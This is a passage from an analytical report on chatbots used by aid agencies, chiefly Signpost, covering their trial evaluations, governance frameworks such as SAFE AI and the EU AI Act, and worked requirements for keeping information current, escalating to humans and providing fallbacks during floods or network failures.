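The chatbot that Signpost went on to build first uses a program called a router to sort each message into one of three categories: requests for contact details, requests for information about services, and requests to speak to a person. Signpost was still working on the third category when it described the system. The software then retrieves passages from a collection of almost 30,000 articles and sends them to the model with 166 standing instructions. One of these is that if the articles don't contain the answer, the model should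 say it doesn't know.

A second, smaller program checks the draft against 58 written rules, one at a time, and rewrites or removes anything that breaks them. One rule requires a list of sources, and another requires the system to alert a person immediately if a user mentions self-harm. The examples Signpost gives are mostly about conduct, such as understanding cultural differences and not promoting violence. None mentions the age of an article, so a draft based on last spring's page about the river road could pass. The description is undated, so the version in the trial may have differed in some details.

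During the trial, a person had the final say over every response the chatbot's users received, and the most sensitive questions never reached the model, according to *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why* (Annan, 2026). Annan is the International Rescue Committee's chief research and innovation officer.

### What the scores measured

The trial ran in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya. Moderators and protection officers, who specialise in keeping people safe from violence and exploitation, judged whether the answers were safe, client-centred and trauma-informed. The share that passed rose from 52% to 77%. Staff also reported working about 70% faster.

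Signpost AI, the project behind the chatbot, defines these criteria in its quality framework. The last column of the table shows how an outdated answer could still meet each one.

| Criterion | What the answer must do | How an outdated answer could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Trauma-informed | Use supportive language that fits the person's tone and concern | The tone can be right whatever the facts |
| Client-centred | Use simple words and deal directly with the person's main concern | It can give last month's opening hours for exactly the clinic they need |
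| Safe | Avoid opinions, stereotypes and politics, keep information confidential, and pass the person to an expert when the escalation criteria apply | It can do all of this and still name a shelter that closed yesterday |

Signpost AI considered other measures, including accuracy, relevance, speed and client satisfaction, but decided that its chosen criteria already covered some of them. Neither the 77% pass rate nor the 23% failure rate measures factual accuracy. A moderator who only compared an answer with the article it came from might pass one that recommended a closed clinic, although a moderator who knew about the closure would presumably fail it. An answer could also fail for sounding cold even if every fact in it was right.

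The framework also has a fourth criterion, managing expectations, which requires a chatbot to be open about its limits. Signpost AI added it after protection officers noticed that chatbots were giving people orders in an authoritative tone. An example of the preferred wording is "Reaching out to X organization would be a good first step". Annan lists only three criteria, so it is unclear whether this one counted towards the pass rate. Gentle wording suits someone deciding whom to ask about an asylum claim, but a service that also carried urgent warnings would need an exception, because "turn back now" is better advice for a driver approaching a flooded bridge.

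The pass rate describes the chatbot's answers before review. What matters to users is how many bad answers got past the moderators:

$$P(\text{faulty answer sent}) = 0.23 \times m$$

where *m* is the share of failing drafts that moderators miss. If they miss one in ten, 2.3% of the answers people receive are faulty. If they miss half, it is 11.5%. The experiments in which people followed wrong advice from AI suggest that agencies should measure *m* instead of assuming that it is small. A fair test would also score answers that moderators wrote without help, since people make mistakes too and might not score 100% on the same criteria.

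It is also hard to tell why the pass rate rose. In *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI*, a report for the digital rights group Access Now, Coppi (2026) writes that evaluators gave continual feedback on the chatbot. Better instructions and new articles may well explain most of the improvement. But the later questions may also have been easier, or the scorers may have become more lenient as they got used to the chatbot's style. To rule out both possibilities, Signpost could put the same questions to the first and last versions and have staff score the answers without knowing which version wrote them.

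The 70% figure for speed could mean that a moderator handles 1.7 times as many messages in an hour, or that each message takes 70% less time, which would be 3.3 times as many. The International Rescue Committee describes it elsewhere as a productivity increase of nearly 70%, which fits the first reading. The moderator in the earlier queue example would then handle 17 cases an hour instead of 10. At 9.5 referrals an hour, this would cut the delay from two hours to eight minutes, but 30 referrals an hour would still be too many.

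The gain would probably be smaller in a real flood. A draft saves time when the answer is already in an article and the moderator only has to check and send it, but it saves very little when the moderator has to phone a school to find out whether its shelter has room. Staff might also work faster because they check less carefully, which wouldn't be apparent from their own estimates of speed.

All these figures, including those in Signpost's June 2025 pilot report, come from the organisation that built the system. Annan also argues publicly for aid organisations to use more AI. But Annan reports that about one in four of the chatbot's answers still failed and that the organisation decided not to let it work alone, which suggests that Annan is not overselling it. Coppi describes Signpost as unusually open for the sector because it publishes testing reports and policies and makes most of its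 code available. Outsiders can inspect these, but they would need the original questions and answers to check the scores.

### From drafts to direct answers

The International Rescue Committee has since relaxed the rule that a person must read everything. It says it has piloted AI agents in eight countries, mostly to support staff but in some places to deal with users directly. It requires that a system respond directly only when "proven reliable", but gives no numerical threshold. Coppi reports that Signpost's automated chatbots handle only low-risk questions.

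A 2025 work plan describes how Signpost intended to decide when a chatbot could answer on its own. Staff would list the kinds of harm an answer could cause, build a bot to assess the risk of each case, and use what they learned from the pilot's failures to set standards for when the AI should respond and when it should defer to a moderator. They would then use a "go/no-go" framework to decide whether the chatbot was ready to answer directly. The framework was due in March 2025, and the plan listed the whole project as about 32% complete. The plan is evidence that Signpost intended to be careful, but not that the resulting standards worked.

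Such standards are harder to set for facts that change quickly, because the same question can carry more risk at some times than at others. The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024) gives the example of a mother from El Salvador who asks the bot for shelter in Mexico and gets a list of providers in her area. In an ordinary week, automating the answer seems reasonable, since she can call the next provider if the first is full. After an earthquake, a list with outdated addresses could send her and her child across a damaged city for nothing.

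One of the plan's targets was to make Signpost's collection of articles 25% more complete, measured by how often the bot's searches came back empty. This measure is a sensible way to find missing articles, but it can't detect outdated ones. If the family asks about the river road and the software finds last spring's page, the search counts as a success. Deleting that page would worsen the score even though it would make the service safer. Signpost would need a second measure, such as the share of answers that rely on a page past its expiry time.

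Another target was to cut the time staff spent evaluating answers by 80%, using an automatic evaluator on a share of the questions. In the guardrail tests described earlier, automatic graders were often too lenient, too strict or inconsistent, which is a good reason to keep comparing such an evaluator with human judgement. The plan also included connecting Signpost to Google's Flood Hub and other climate warning systems, which would give the service live data on hazards, but not on road closures or shelter places.

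According to data.org's page *International Rescue Committee (IRC)*, Signpost completed pilots of its AI assistant in six countries, adding Mexico and Libya to the original four. The pilots served 9,202 people, a small fraction of the roughly 20 million Signpost has reached since 2015. Nearly 591,000 of those 20 million had one-to-one help from moderators, so letting the assistant answer even a modest share of them directly would involve far more people than the pilots did.

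According to the same page, the service was running 99% of the time. That is probably reliable enough for questions about a work permit, but the remaining 1% adds up to about 88 hours a year, and outages are more likely when a surge of messages or a damaged network strains the service. The annual figure would be the same even if most of those hours fell during a flood, so a crisis service should report its availability during emergencies separately.

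A good trial result may also no longer hold after a supplier changes the model. Coppi describes how Tessa, the US National Eating Disorder Association's chatbot, gave pre-written responses until its supplier, Cass, added generative AI in an upgrade. Tessa then began giving potentially harmful answers, and the association took it down. The association says it never knew about the change, while Cass says the contract allowed it. Signpost's chatbot also relies on models that commercial companies build and maintain, so its 77% applies to the version that staff scored. A replacement might do much better, but staff would have to test it to find out.

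### A food ration restored in Bangladesh

InfoSheba is Signpost's service for Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi host communities, according to the International Rescue Committee. In April 2026, the news site Rest of World reported that a refugee had recovered her food assistance through it. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certification, retells the story, saying that she was a mother who had lost access to food aid and that InfoSheba quickly escalated her problem.

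The National's *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (2026) appears to describe the same case in more detail. It calls the woman Razia and says someone had wrongly removed her from a food register. It says her chatbot "investigated and reinstated her within the day", but later credits the chatbot with escalating the problem to a human decision maker. The second description is much more plausible, because an information service doesn't normally have the authority to change a food register. The chatbot's useful contribution would have been to recognise that Razia's problem needed a person and pass it to the right one.

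Razia's case is the best illustration in the humanitarian evidence of why escalation to a person matters. A system with perfect access to documents could have explained the food assistance rules to her and still left her hungry, because the register was wrong and only a person could correct it. The National contrasts her with Azmat, an elderly man who couldn't update his biometrics (records such as fingerprints used to confirm identity). An automated system cut off his aid, and he couldn't reach anyone to appeal to.

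Still, this is one success, and Signpost probably chose it. Pulse Augur, which summarises news articles, lists Signpost's programme director, Andre Heller, as the author of the Rest of World piece. Razia's story would be true even if 100 people had asked about lost food aid and only she had got it back. Judging how well InfoSheba's escalation works would require knowing how many people asked, how many of their cases reached a person, how many got their aid back and how long it took.

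A correction within a day may restore someone's food before the next distribution, but this depends on having staff to handle escalated cases. The National reports that aid agencies have lost a third of their staff and closed hundreds of field offices. A chatbot can still collect cases after those cuts, but fewer people will be available to resolve them.

### Two prototypes with slower-changing information

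The Refugee Solidarity Network (RSN) made a prototype chatbot that uses language models to give asylum seekers legal information, building on a decade of work with Refugee Rights Turkey on legal protection for refugees in Turkey. RSN's *Navigating Humanitarian AI* reports preliminary findings from the prototype. RSN sees potential benefits but concludes that responsible use would take significant investment. Its main concerns include factual inaccuracy, bias and privacy.

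Legal information should be easier to keep up to date than information about road conditions, because a lawyer can review the relevant page when a new rule comes out. But mistakes can still have serious consequences, as with those about appeal deadlines in Mozilla.ai's test. A prototype can show that such a service is technically possible, but to find out whether it helps, RSN would have to follow asylum seekers over several months and check whether they filed the right documents on time.

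The Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC) built a chatbot for a lower-risk group of users, its own staff, to help them find policies and other internal documents. The team built a working prototype in three months with one of Meta's Llama models. They chose a small model to keep costs down and because the task was to find information, not create it. The chatbot runs in the NRC's own cloud and may eventually be small enough for a local server in places with poor connections. Staff could then search the documents during a network failure, though the documents could not be updated until the connection returned.

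Elrha describes the model as trained solely on the council's own information. This can't be literally true of a Llama model, which Meta has already trained on a large amount of other text. The council's documents add to what the model learned from that text but don't replace it, which is one reason the model also needs strict instructions to stay within the documents.

In early testing, the chatbot could merge passages from documents on different subjects into an answer that wasn't quite accurate, and it could refer to out-of-date documents. In response, the team decided which documents to include and how to handle different versions of the same policy, and had the chatbot link to its sources. They also found they needed "knowledge owners", people who know a policy well enough to tell when an answer is wrong.

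Those knowledge owners are probably the most important part of the design for keeping information current. Staff can use a link to confirm that the chatbot copied a policy correctly, but someone has to know that headquarters replaced the policy last week. The same method would be hard to use for tracking whether a road is open, because the person who knows best may be a police officer at the barrier who has never heard of the chatbot.

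As of June 2025, the council was about to open the prototype to a small group of staff. It planned to measure accuracy, quality and the time saved over a manual search. It has not published figures that could be compared with Signpost's. Any comparison would need care, because Signpost's users couldn't be expected to know an aid agency's documents.

Most other systems are at a similarly early stage. Coppi interviewed 70 people from humanitarian organisations, companies, universities and other groups, and found that most of the systems in use were still experiments or pilots. Forecasting and early-warning tools were more mature, partly because the teams that use them already had good data. But interviewees said organisations hadn't yet built even these tools into their decision-making effectively.

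### How many aid workers use AI

Aid workers' own use of AI has spread much faster than these official projects. In 2025, the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, which trains aid workers, and Data Friendly Space, which builds data tools for crises, studied how aid workers use it. Coppi gives two results from a survey of 2,500 workers. *How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research*, by Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala, gives others that seem to come from the same survey.

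| Measure (2025) | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who had tried AI tools | 93% | Coppi |
| Workers who used AI tools every week | about 70% | Edwards and colleagues |
| Organisations that offered any AI training | under two-thirds | Edwards and colleagues |
| Organisations with a formal AI policy | under 25% | Edwards and colleagues |
| Organisations that had integrated AI | 8% | Coppi |

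The first and last rows measure different things, which helps explain the gap between them. Someone who once asked ChatGPT to tidy up an email has tried an AI tool, but an organisation has to buy, test and connect a tool to integrate it. The weekly figure is a better guide to ordinary use, but it doesn't show what people used AI for. Most of the uses that Edwards and colleagues describe are internal, such as summarising documents and drafting reports.

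The figures for organisations should be treated with even more caution, because the survey questioned individual workers rather than organisations. A large agency with hundreds of respondents could be counted hundreds of times, and a local charity only once. Some workers may also not know that their employer has a policy, which would make the policy figure too low, although a policy that staff have never heard of is unlikely to affect how they use a chatbot.

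People who already use AI are probably more willing to fill in a survey about it. Let *u* be the true share of aid workers who use AI every week, and suppose that users are *r* times as likely to respond as non-users. The share of users among the respondents, *s*, is then

$$s = \frac{ru}{ru + (1-u)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = \frac{s}{s + r(1-s)}.$$

As an illustration, with *s* at 70%, the true share would be about 54% if users were twice as likely to respond as non-users, and 44% if they were three times as likely. These differences are much larger than the sampling error in a random sample of 2,500 people, which would usually be less than two percentage points, so a large sample gives very little protection against this kind of bias. Even if the bias were strong, it would still be true that many aid workers use AI, but the exact percentage might be wrong.

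Surveys of other groups within the sector have produced different results. Coppi reports that respondents to a Centre for Humanitarian Action survey cited data protection, a lack of trust and doubts about reliability as the main barriers to adopting AI. In a survey led by Sphere, a body that sets humanitarian standards, the top barrier was a lack of technical expertise. Both results could be accurate for the people surveyed, because a data protection officer and the only computer technician in a field office would probably give different answers even within the same agency.

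None of these surveys measures how often AI gives aid workers wrong information, because workers can report only the mistakes they notice. If a field officer asks a chatbot which clinic is open and passes the answer to a family, neither may learn that the clinic had closed. The officer could still truthfully report that AI is helpful and saves time. The family wouldn't know a chatbot was involved, since they got the advice from a person they trust.

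Coppi found that staff who use AI on their own initiative often rely on free or cheap versions, which tend to perform worse than paid ones. Managers can't check whether an unapproved tool searches for current information, and won't know which of its answers to correct when a fact changes. An agency could therefore require strict human review of its official chatbot's answers while its staff send unchecked answers from another one.

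Edwards and colleagues studied a few organisations more closely. They wrote their report as master's students at the London School of Economics for ACCORD, a department of the Austrian Red Cross that gathers information about conditions in asylum seekers' countries of origin. Between December 2025 and March 2026, they interviewed people from organisations including CARE International UK and the United Nations Development Programme, as well as specialists in AI governance.

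ACCORD uses a version of ChatGPT to write short summaries in English and German for its public database. Its reviewers found and corrected details that the model had invented in some of them. Officials use such information to decide asylum claims, so an invented ceasefire, for example, could make a dangerous region appear safe to return to. CARE International UK uses AI to check project data for inconsistencies and to edit text, and its staff also review the output.

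The corrections show that the review catches some errors, but not how many it misses. ACCORD could estimate this by having two people check the same summaries separately. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 12 are the same. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If the second reviewer is equally good at finding all errors, those 15 are also about 60% of the total, which is therefore

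$$\frac{20 \times 15}{12} = 25.$$

Together, the two reviewers found 23 different errors, so about two probably remain. Signpost could use the same method to estimate how many bad answers its moderators miss. But the calculation assumes that reviewers miss errors independently. If both rely on the same outdated article, they will miss the same stale answers, and the estimate will be too low.

Edwards and colleagues interviewed only people who were willing to discuss their AI policies, mostly at Western, English-speaking organisations. They acknowledge this and compared the interviews with published policies and research. They also left out uses such as logistics and aid distribution, which partly explains their finding that AI mainly plays a supporting role.

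Local groups may use AI differently. Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms are volunteer networks that coordinate aid through WhatsApp groups. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) reports that they have helped more than 11.5 million people since the war began in 2023, including by carrying out evacuations, while many international organisations have left the country. Drawing on the Academy's work for 2026, it describes how AI has become an important way for them to obtain international resources. Using AI to improve a funding application does not put anyone in physical danger, but using it to plan an evacuation could. Because the same volunteers do both kinds of work, a survey that recorded only whether they use AI would not distinguish between these uses.

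### What affected people want

Aid workers' opinions are a poor substitute for those of the people they serve. Some evidence of what those people think comes from Lebanon, where the aid organisation Solidarités International tried a chatbot called SOLIS. Pierluigi, de France and Weiss report in *Humanitarian organisations and affected communities* that a significant proportion of its users preferred the bot to human staff on certain topics, but they don't give the proportion or name the topics. They interpret the result mainly as a sign that people trusted the organisation behind the bot.

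Privacy is another possible explanation. Someone might find it easier to ask a machine about debt or violence at home than to tell a staff member who could know their neighbours. A bot also answers immediately, and people don't feel they are wasting its time. To find out which of these reasons matters, researchers would need to ask about each topic separately and check whether people had ever managed to reach a human.

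The preference also doesn't show that people want a language model, because Solidarités International rejected generative AI for direct contact with users. SOLIS guides them through a fixed set of choices to messages that staff have written and approved. The American Red Cross made a similar choice for its chatbot, Clara, which Pierluigi and colleagues say doesn't use generative AI. A fixed message can still go out of date, but staff can find and change every copy, which is far harder with advice that a model writes anew each time.

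The people who answer surveys about a chatbot are usually those who managed to use it. People who have no phone or can't read have less chance to complain, and others may have given up after a bad answer. People who depend on an organisation for food or cash may also hesitate to criticise its new service, especially if they suspect that their answers aren't anonymous. All of this would tend to make a chatbot look more popular than it is.

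People may also use a service because they have no alternative. Pierluigi and colleagues describe Wysa, a mental health chatbot, as a last resort for people with no access to a therapist. A high number of conversations would show that these people need help, but not that they would choose a chatbot if a therapist were available. Similarly, Signpost's 20 million users are good evidence of demand for information but very weak evidence of demand for AI. The International Rescue Committee says that personal help from its social workers made the difference to people, and that it turned to AI because this help was hard to expand.

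Satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether answers were current. It would be more useful to ask people whether they would prefer an immediate answer from a page last checked that morning or a half-hour wait while someone phones the school. Researchers would have to ask this both in a quiet month and soon after a flood, since people may be much less willing to wait once they have seen how fast the water rises. The answers could help a service estimate how much weight to give delay in the rule for when to escalate, which designers currently have to guess.

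## What humanitarian deployments are required to do about updating, escalation and human fallback

Humanitarian AI has many principles but few rules specific enough for an agency to determine how much a half-hour wait matters. The most detailed guidance is voluntary, and the main binding law covers emergency dispatch much more clearly than it covers a chatbot that tells people where to find shelter.

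### Policies and voluntary standards

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works in armed conflicts, adopted an AI policy in 2024 that covers all its uses of AI, though other agencies don't have to follow it. The policy's central principle is that humans must stay in control of decisions that affect people's lives, rights and dignity.

It is unclear how the principle of human control applies to advice. If a chatbot tells a family that the river road is open, the family still decides whether to drive, so an agency could claim that a human was in control. The principle offers more protection if it also covers the agency's decision to let a chatbot answer questions about roads.

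The preface to the policy's Persian edition, ICRC's *ایجاد رویکردی بشردوستانه و مسئولانه* (2025), acknowledges that the document probably can't address every question that arises as AI changes. In *Trying to square the circle*, a reflection on building the policy, ICRC adviser Devidal (2024) describes humanitarian organisations as struggling to find effective safeguards. Edwards and colleagues note that published policies tend to leave out internal operational detail, so an agency may have a good fact-checking system that outsiders can't see.

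The UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, and its refugee agency, UNHCR, have set broad expectations. *SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that OCHA has called for heightened standards of accountability for AI in crises, and that UNHCR has stressed data dignity and community trust. Separate inter-agency guidance on data responsibility covers managing data safely, ethically and effectively, but an agency could protect every user's personal data and still give them unsafe advice, such as directing them down a closed road.

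The Core Humanitarian Standard, revised in 2024, is a voluntary set of commitments to people in crises, including that they can raise complaints and have them addressed. For a chatbot, this implies that users need a way to report wrong answers. If staff read complaints only once a week, they will see a report of a wrong answer about a river road too late to help the next family who asks.

Some of these ideas are older than language-model chatbots. In 2023 the IFRC advised that people should always know when they are talking to a bot and how to contact a human. The IFRC interviewed 11 practitioners and surveyed five more, and several described "double work", such as reading through a bot's conversations to check that people had got what they needed. An agency that introduces a chatbot to save staff time therefore has to budget for staff to oversee it.

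### What SAFE AI asks for

SAFE AI is an attempt to give the whole humanitarian sector shared rules. The CDAC Network, an alliance that works on trustworthy information in crises, developed it with the Alan Turing Institute and Humanitarian AI Advisory, using UK government funding. McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve argue in *The governance gap in humanitarian AI* that no sector-wide governance exists yet and that individual agencies' policies can't substitute for it.

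The framework is not binding and does not certify anyone, although it often uses words such as "must" and "mandatory". Donors could make it binding by writing it into grant agreements, and UK officials have urged other donors to align their expectations with it. For now, agencies approve and monitor their own systems, and independent audits are planned for a second phase. The details below come from version 1.1, published in May 2026. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* page says version 1.2 replaced it in August, so an agency adopting the framework should check the newer text.

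The family's assistant would fall into Tier 3, the highest of three risk levels, because it serves the public directly and affects access to information. McElhinney and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes one to two days for Tier 1 and one to two weeks for Tier 2, but they give no fixed time for Tier 3. An agency planning to use such an assistant in a flood must therefore do most of this work beforehand.

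*SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) advises limiting Tier 3 chatbots to low-risk topics, "e.g. office hours". It recommends fixed, expert-verified text for more sensitive topics, and for high-risk ones, such as mental health advice, it recommends not using AI and providing an alternative. This is sensible in an ordinary week, but during a flood the agency would have to move a question about opening hours, such as "Is the shelter open?", to a higher-risk category even though the wording hasn't changed.

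The guidance also calls for strict human review at Tier 3, where AI output is only a recommendation for an expert to evaluate. It is therefore unclear whether a chatbot may answer even a question about office hours without someone checking the answer first.

McElhinney and colleagues require busy or public-facing systems at Tiers 2 and 3 to be formally reassessed at least every three months. People must also review the output of generative systems every month. A disaster, an escalation in fighting, a lost data source or a connection failure triggers an immediate reassessment. These reviews examine the system as a whole, so they can't replace checks on individual facts. If a road's status lasts 12 hours on average, it will change about 180 times between quarterly reviews.

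Before launch, the agency must name a person with the authority to pause, modify or shut down the system, and publish that person's role and contact details. The team that builds the system shouldn't also approve it. When something goes wrong at Tier 2 or 3, staff must notify the named person within 24 hours. A flood could be over by then, so a moderator who learns that the chatbot is recommending a closed road should be able to turn off its road answers immediately and notify the manager afterwards.

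If an agency pauses a system that people depend on, it must tell them in advance what alternative is available. It can do this for planned maintenance but not for a sudden failure, so people need to know the alternative from the day the service opens.

### Where the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its strictest duties depend on a system's purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate emergency calls, decide which emergency services to send first or triage emergency patients. The family's assistant would not be on that list just for answering questions about roads and shelters, although a wrong answer could be as dangerous as a wrong decision about who gets an ambulance first. A lighter duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI applies to chatbots more generally.

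Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing each case.

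The EU has postponed these high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Even then, many humanitarian uses will fall outside them. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. It mainly covers systems sold or used in the EU, organisations established there, and systems whose output is used there. The Act would not normally cover a volunteer network in Sudan that runs its own chatbot for local people.

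A European charity using the same chatbot in Sudan could be covered, but the high-risk duties would apply only if the chatbot were used for one of the listed purposes. UN agencies also have legal immunities that make national enforcement difficult. A humanitarian service therefore can't assume that the law will set rules for updating, escalation or human fallback.

### Working requirements for updating

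The tables below combine what the documents require with the evidence and theory discussed earlier. "Stated" means a governing document contains the requirement. "Supported" means experiments or trials give a reason for the requirement, though they may not have tested the exact rule. "Inferred" means the requirement follows from the theory or from how the equipment works.

| Updating requirement | Status | Basis |
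|---|---|---|
| Store the time of the last check and an expiry time with each fact | Supported | Large models often overlooked old dates but followed an explicit end date |
| Set checking intervals by type of fact, and shorten them when a warning is in force | Inferred | Staleness formula |
| Distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked" | Supported | Alert replay and tests of failed tools |
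| Stop using a fact when it expires, and switch off a whole topic when its source fails | Inferred | Staleness formula |
| Require suppliers to report model changes, and keep the right to delay updates | Stated | McElhinney and colleagues |
| Reassess the system after a disaster, an escalation in fighting or the loss of a data source | Stated | McElhinney and colleagues |

The 95% standard used earlier gives a checking interval for each type of fact. The durations are again illustrations.

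| Fact | Average duration | Longest gap between checks |
|---|---|---|
| A road during a flood | 2 hours | 6 minutes |
| A road in ordinary weather | 12 hours | 37 minutes |
| Whether a shelter has room | 24 hours | 74 minutes |
| A clinic's opening hours | 30 days | 37 hours |
| A legal procedure | 1 year | 19 days |

The police could report each road closure when it happens and also send a regular "no change" message, which would be more realistic than having someone phone them about every road every six minutes. Without the regular message, a lack of reports could mean either that the roads are still open or that the police have lost their connection.

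The software should show one of four results in fixed text that the model can't rewrite: an alert is active, the check found no alert, the check failed, or the alert service doesn't cover the place.

The agency should decide in advance when to stop answering questions on a topic. For example, it could stop all answers about road status if two scheduled updates fail to arrive, or if two users separately report water on a road listed as open. Someone could use false reports to trigger the second condition, which is a real risk in a war, so a person should be able to restore the answers quickly after checking the road.

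### Working requirements for escalation

| Escalation requirement | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are using a bot and how to reach a person | Stated | IFRC and McElhinney and colleagues |
| Escalate signs of danger to life, whatever the model's confidence | Supported | Chatbots were confident when they underrated emergencies |
| Escalate when a fact the user needs has expired or the user disputes it | Inferred | Staleness formula |
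| Set a maximum wait based on how long the user has to act | Inferred | Escalation rule |
| Call in reserve staff when an official warning arrives | Inferred | Queue calculation |
| Name a person with authority to pause the system | Stated | McElhinney and colleagues |
| Give someone on every shift authority to switch off a topic | Inferred | Emergencies happen outside office hours |

The maximum acceptable wait for a human reply depends on the question. Someone asking about an asylum form may be able to wait until the next day. But if a river road will flood in 30 minutes and a family needs 10 minutes to cross its low stretch, a human responder has at most 20 minutes to reply. If the queue is longer than that, the service should direct the family to the fallback instead.

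A week has 168 hours, so keeping one moderator on duty day and night takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays or illness. Keeping four on duty throughout a long emergency takes about 17 people. A small agency probably can't afford this alone, but several agencies could share a reserve team if they also shared their information and gave the team authority to act on it.

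Relying on one named person creates a similar problem, because someone who works 40 hours a week is absent for more than three-quarters of the time a round-the-clock service is running. A deputy on each shift needs the authority to switch off a topic and confidence that managers won't punish a reasonable decision that turns out to be unnecessary.

### Working requirements for fallback

| Fallback requirement | Status | Basis |
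|---|---|---|
| Tell people what alternative exists when the system is paused | Stated | McElhinney and colleagues |
| Run a telephone line with its own staff | Inferred | Shared staff would face both surges at once |
| Put the time of the check and an expiry time in text messages | Inferred | Messages can arrive late |
| Agree on broadcasts with local radio stations beforehand | Inferred | Radio still works when phone networks fail |
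| Print advice that changes slowly, with a date | Inferred | Paper needs no power but can't be updated |
| Limit an offline model to approved, slow-changing advice and dated records | Inferred | An offline device can't see new changes |

A telephone line lets people describe their own problem, but it needs a working network and enough staff to answer. A text message may get through when the internet is too slow for an app, but a standard one holds 160 characters in the basic Latin alphabet and only 70 in Arabic script. A Pashto warning may therefore need several parts, and its most important words should come first in case the rest is delayed.

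Radio can reach thousands of people at once, including those who have never heard of the chatbot, but it can't answer individual questions. In a war, armed groups can also hear which route civilians have been told to use. A printed sheet works without electricity. It should include evacuation maps, radio frequencies and the addresses of staffed sites, but it shouldn't list any road as open.

McElhinney and colleagues list small models that run on a phone or other local device as an option where connections are poor. Such a model could still explain what to pack or translate a saved message during a power cut, but it wouldn't have information about current conditions. In the tests of outdated documents, smaller models also responded less to explicit end dates.

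Ordinary software on the device should therefore control which saved facts the model may use. A phone's clock works without a connection, so the software can remove expired entries. An offline model could tell the family to keep out of moving water and give them the clinic's address and the date someone last checked it. It shouldn't tell them that the road is open, that there are no alerts or that the shelter has room. It also mustn't claim to have passed their question to a person when the message is still on the phone.

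An agency can't withdraw a faulty model from a phone it can't reach. The downloaded model should therefore have its own expiry date, after which the phone shows only the approved text. McElhinney and colleagues point out that a freely available model may have no supplier to monitor it or notify about problems, so the agency has to assign that work to its own staff.

### When a road closes and the network is down

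Suppose a moderator confirms at 1:40 p.m. that the river road is open, and the family's phone saves the information. The network fails at 1:50. The weather service issues a flood warning at 1:55, and the police close the road at 2:00. At 2:10 the family asks the model on their phone whether the road is open.

The phone hasn't received the warning. If it applies the ordinary 37-minute limit, the saved entry is valid until 2:17, so the phone will wrongly show them that the road is open. To prevent this, an offline phone should always apply the shortest limit for that type of fact, which here is six minutes. With that limit, the entry would have expired at 1:46, before the network failed.

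This makes the phone less useful on an ordinary day, when it will often refuse to repeat information that is still correct, but the tradeoff seems reasonable. If the road's status changes every two hours on average during a flood, the result of a 1:40 check has a 78% chance of still being correct at 2:10. By the time the family reaches the low stretch 40 minutes later, the chance has fallen to 56%.

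The phone should instead show an approved message that it can't check the road, along with the local radio frequency and the warning about moving water. The officer at the barrier reports the closure by two-way radio to the emergency office. The person on duty there passes it to the radio station, which broadcasts the time of the closure and a route that someone has just checked. If no safe route is known, the station should say so and tell people where to get help.

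A family that leaves before the broadcast may hear it in the car. If they don't, a volunteer at the chapel can turn them back before the low stretch. Without the volunteer, the police barrier might still stop them, but by then they would have lost 40 minutes and the road behind them might be flooded.

Text messages can be delayed in the network, so one that reads "River road open" could arrive at 4 p.m. and seem new. If it reads "River road open at 1:40 p.m. Do not use this message after 1:46", the recipient can see that it has expired. Even so, the agency should avoid sending "open" messages during a flood, since it may not be able to correct them.

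The grandmother whose insulin has spoiled can't wait for the network to return. The phone should show that it hasn't sent her case to anyone and direct the family to the nearest staffed medical point on the saved or printed list. That point might have closed, so the list should include a second one that can be reached by a different road.

When the network returns, the phone should download new alerts and road reports before it answers anything else. The family's question from 2:10 may also reach a moderator then. The moderator should first find out where the family is and whether they are safe, because an answer about the river road may no longer be useful. The agency should then record how well each route worked, including whether anyone heard the broadcast.

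### Whether an imperfect answer is better than none

Aid cuts are the strongest argument for using AI before it is very reliable. Annan reports that aid has fallen by 25% since 2024, while almost 260 million people need assistance. If an agency has lost the moderator who would have answered a family's question, it may have to choose between giving an imperfect answer and giving none. Practitioners made a similar argument to the IFRC in 2023, saying they hoped bots would free staff from answering the same questions 30 times a day.

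Critics reply that affected people have little protection when the answer is wrong, because they may depend on the agency for food and have no way to check its advice. Annan accepts this, writing that people in crisis have the least power to refuse a technology or contest its errors, and therefore argues for testing and human review. McElhinney and colleagues are stricter, and say an agency should pause, redesign or stop if cost pressure is its main reason for using AI and it lacks clear evidence that AI will help people.

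The National questions how much AI could make up for the cuts even if it worked well. It estimates that about 40% of humanitarian effort is office work and that AI has improved efficiency by about 25% in some industries. Multiplying the two gives a saving of 10% of total effort, while agencies have lost a third of their staff. This estimate is rough because the article gives no source for the 40%. Answering questions is likely to be one of the tasks where AI saves the most time.

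Supporters can reply that an agency's refusal won't stop people from using AI. The woman in Tehran asked ChatGPT because it was available, and many aid workers already use tools their employers haven't approved. A supervised chatbot with recent road checks could be much safer than whatever the family would otherwise use. This is a good argument for offering a service, but people may trust an answer more when it comes from an aid agency, so the same mistake could do more harm.

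An agency should compare a chatbot with the staff it used to have and with simpler alternatives, not only with offering nothing. A recorded telephone message or a web page with five road reports costs little to run and doesn't invent answers.

Suppose a correct answer brings a benefit *B* compared with no answer, and a wrong one does harm *H*. Answering is better on average if the chance of being right, *a*, satisfies

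$$a > \frac{H}{B+H}.$$

If a wrong answer about an aid form wastes as much time as a correct one saves, answering helps when the system is right more than half the time. If a false report that a road is open does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, answering helps only when the system is right more than 90% of the time. An agency may therefore be justified in letting an imperfect chatbot explain forms while forbidding it to report road conditions.

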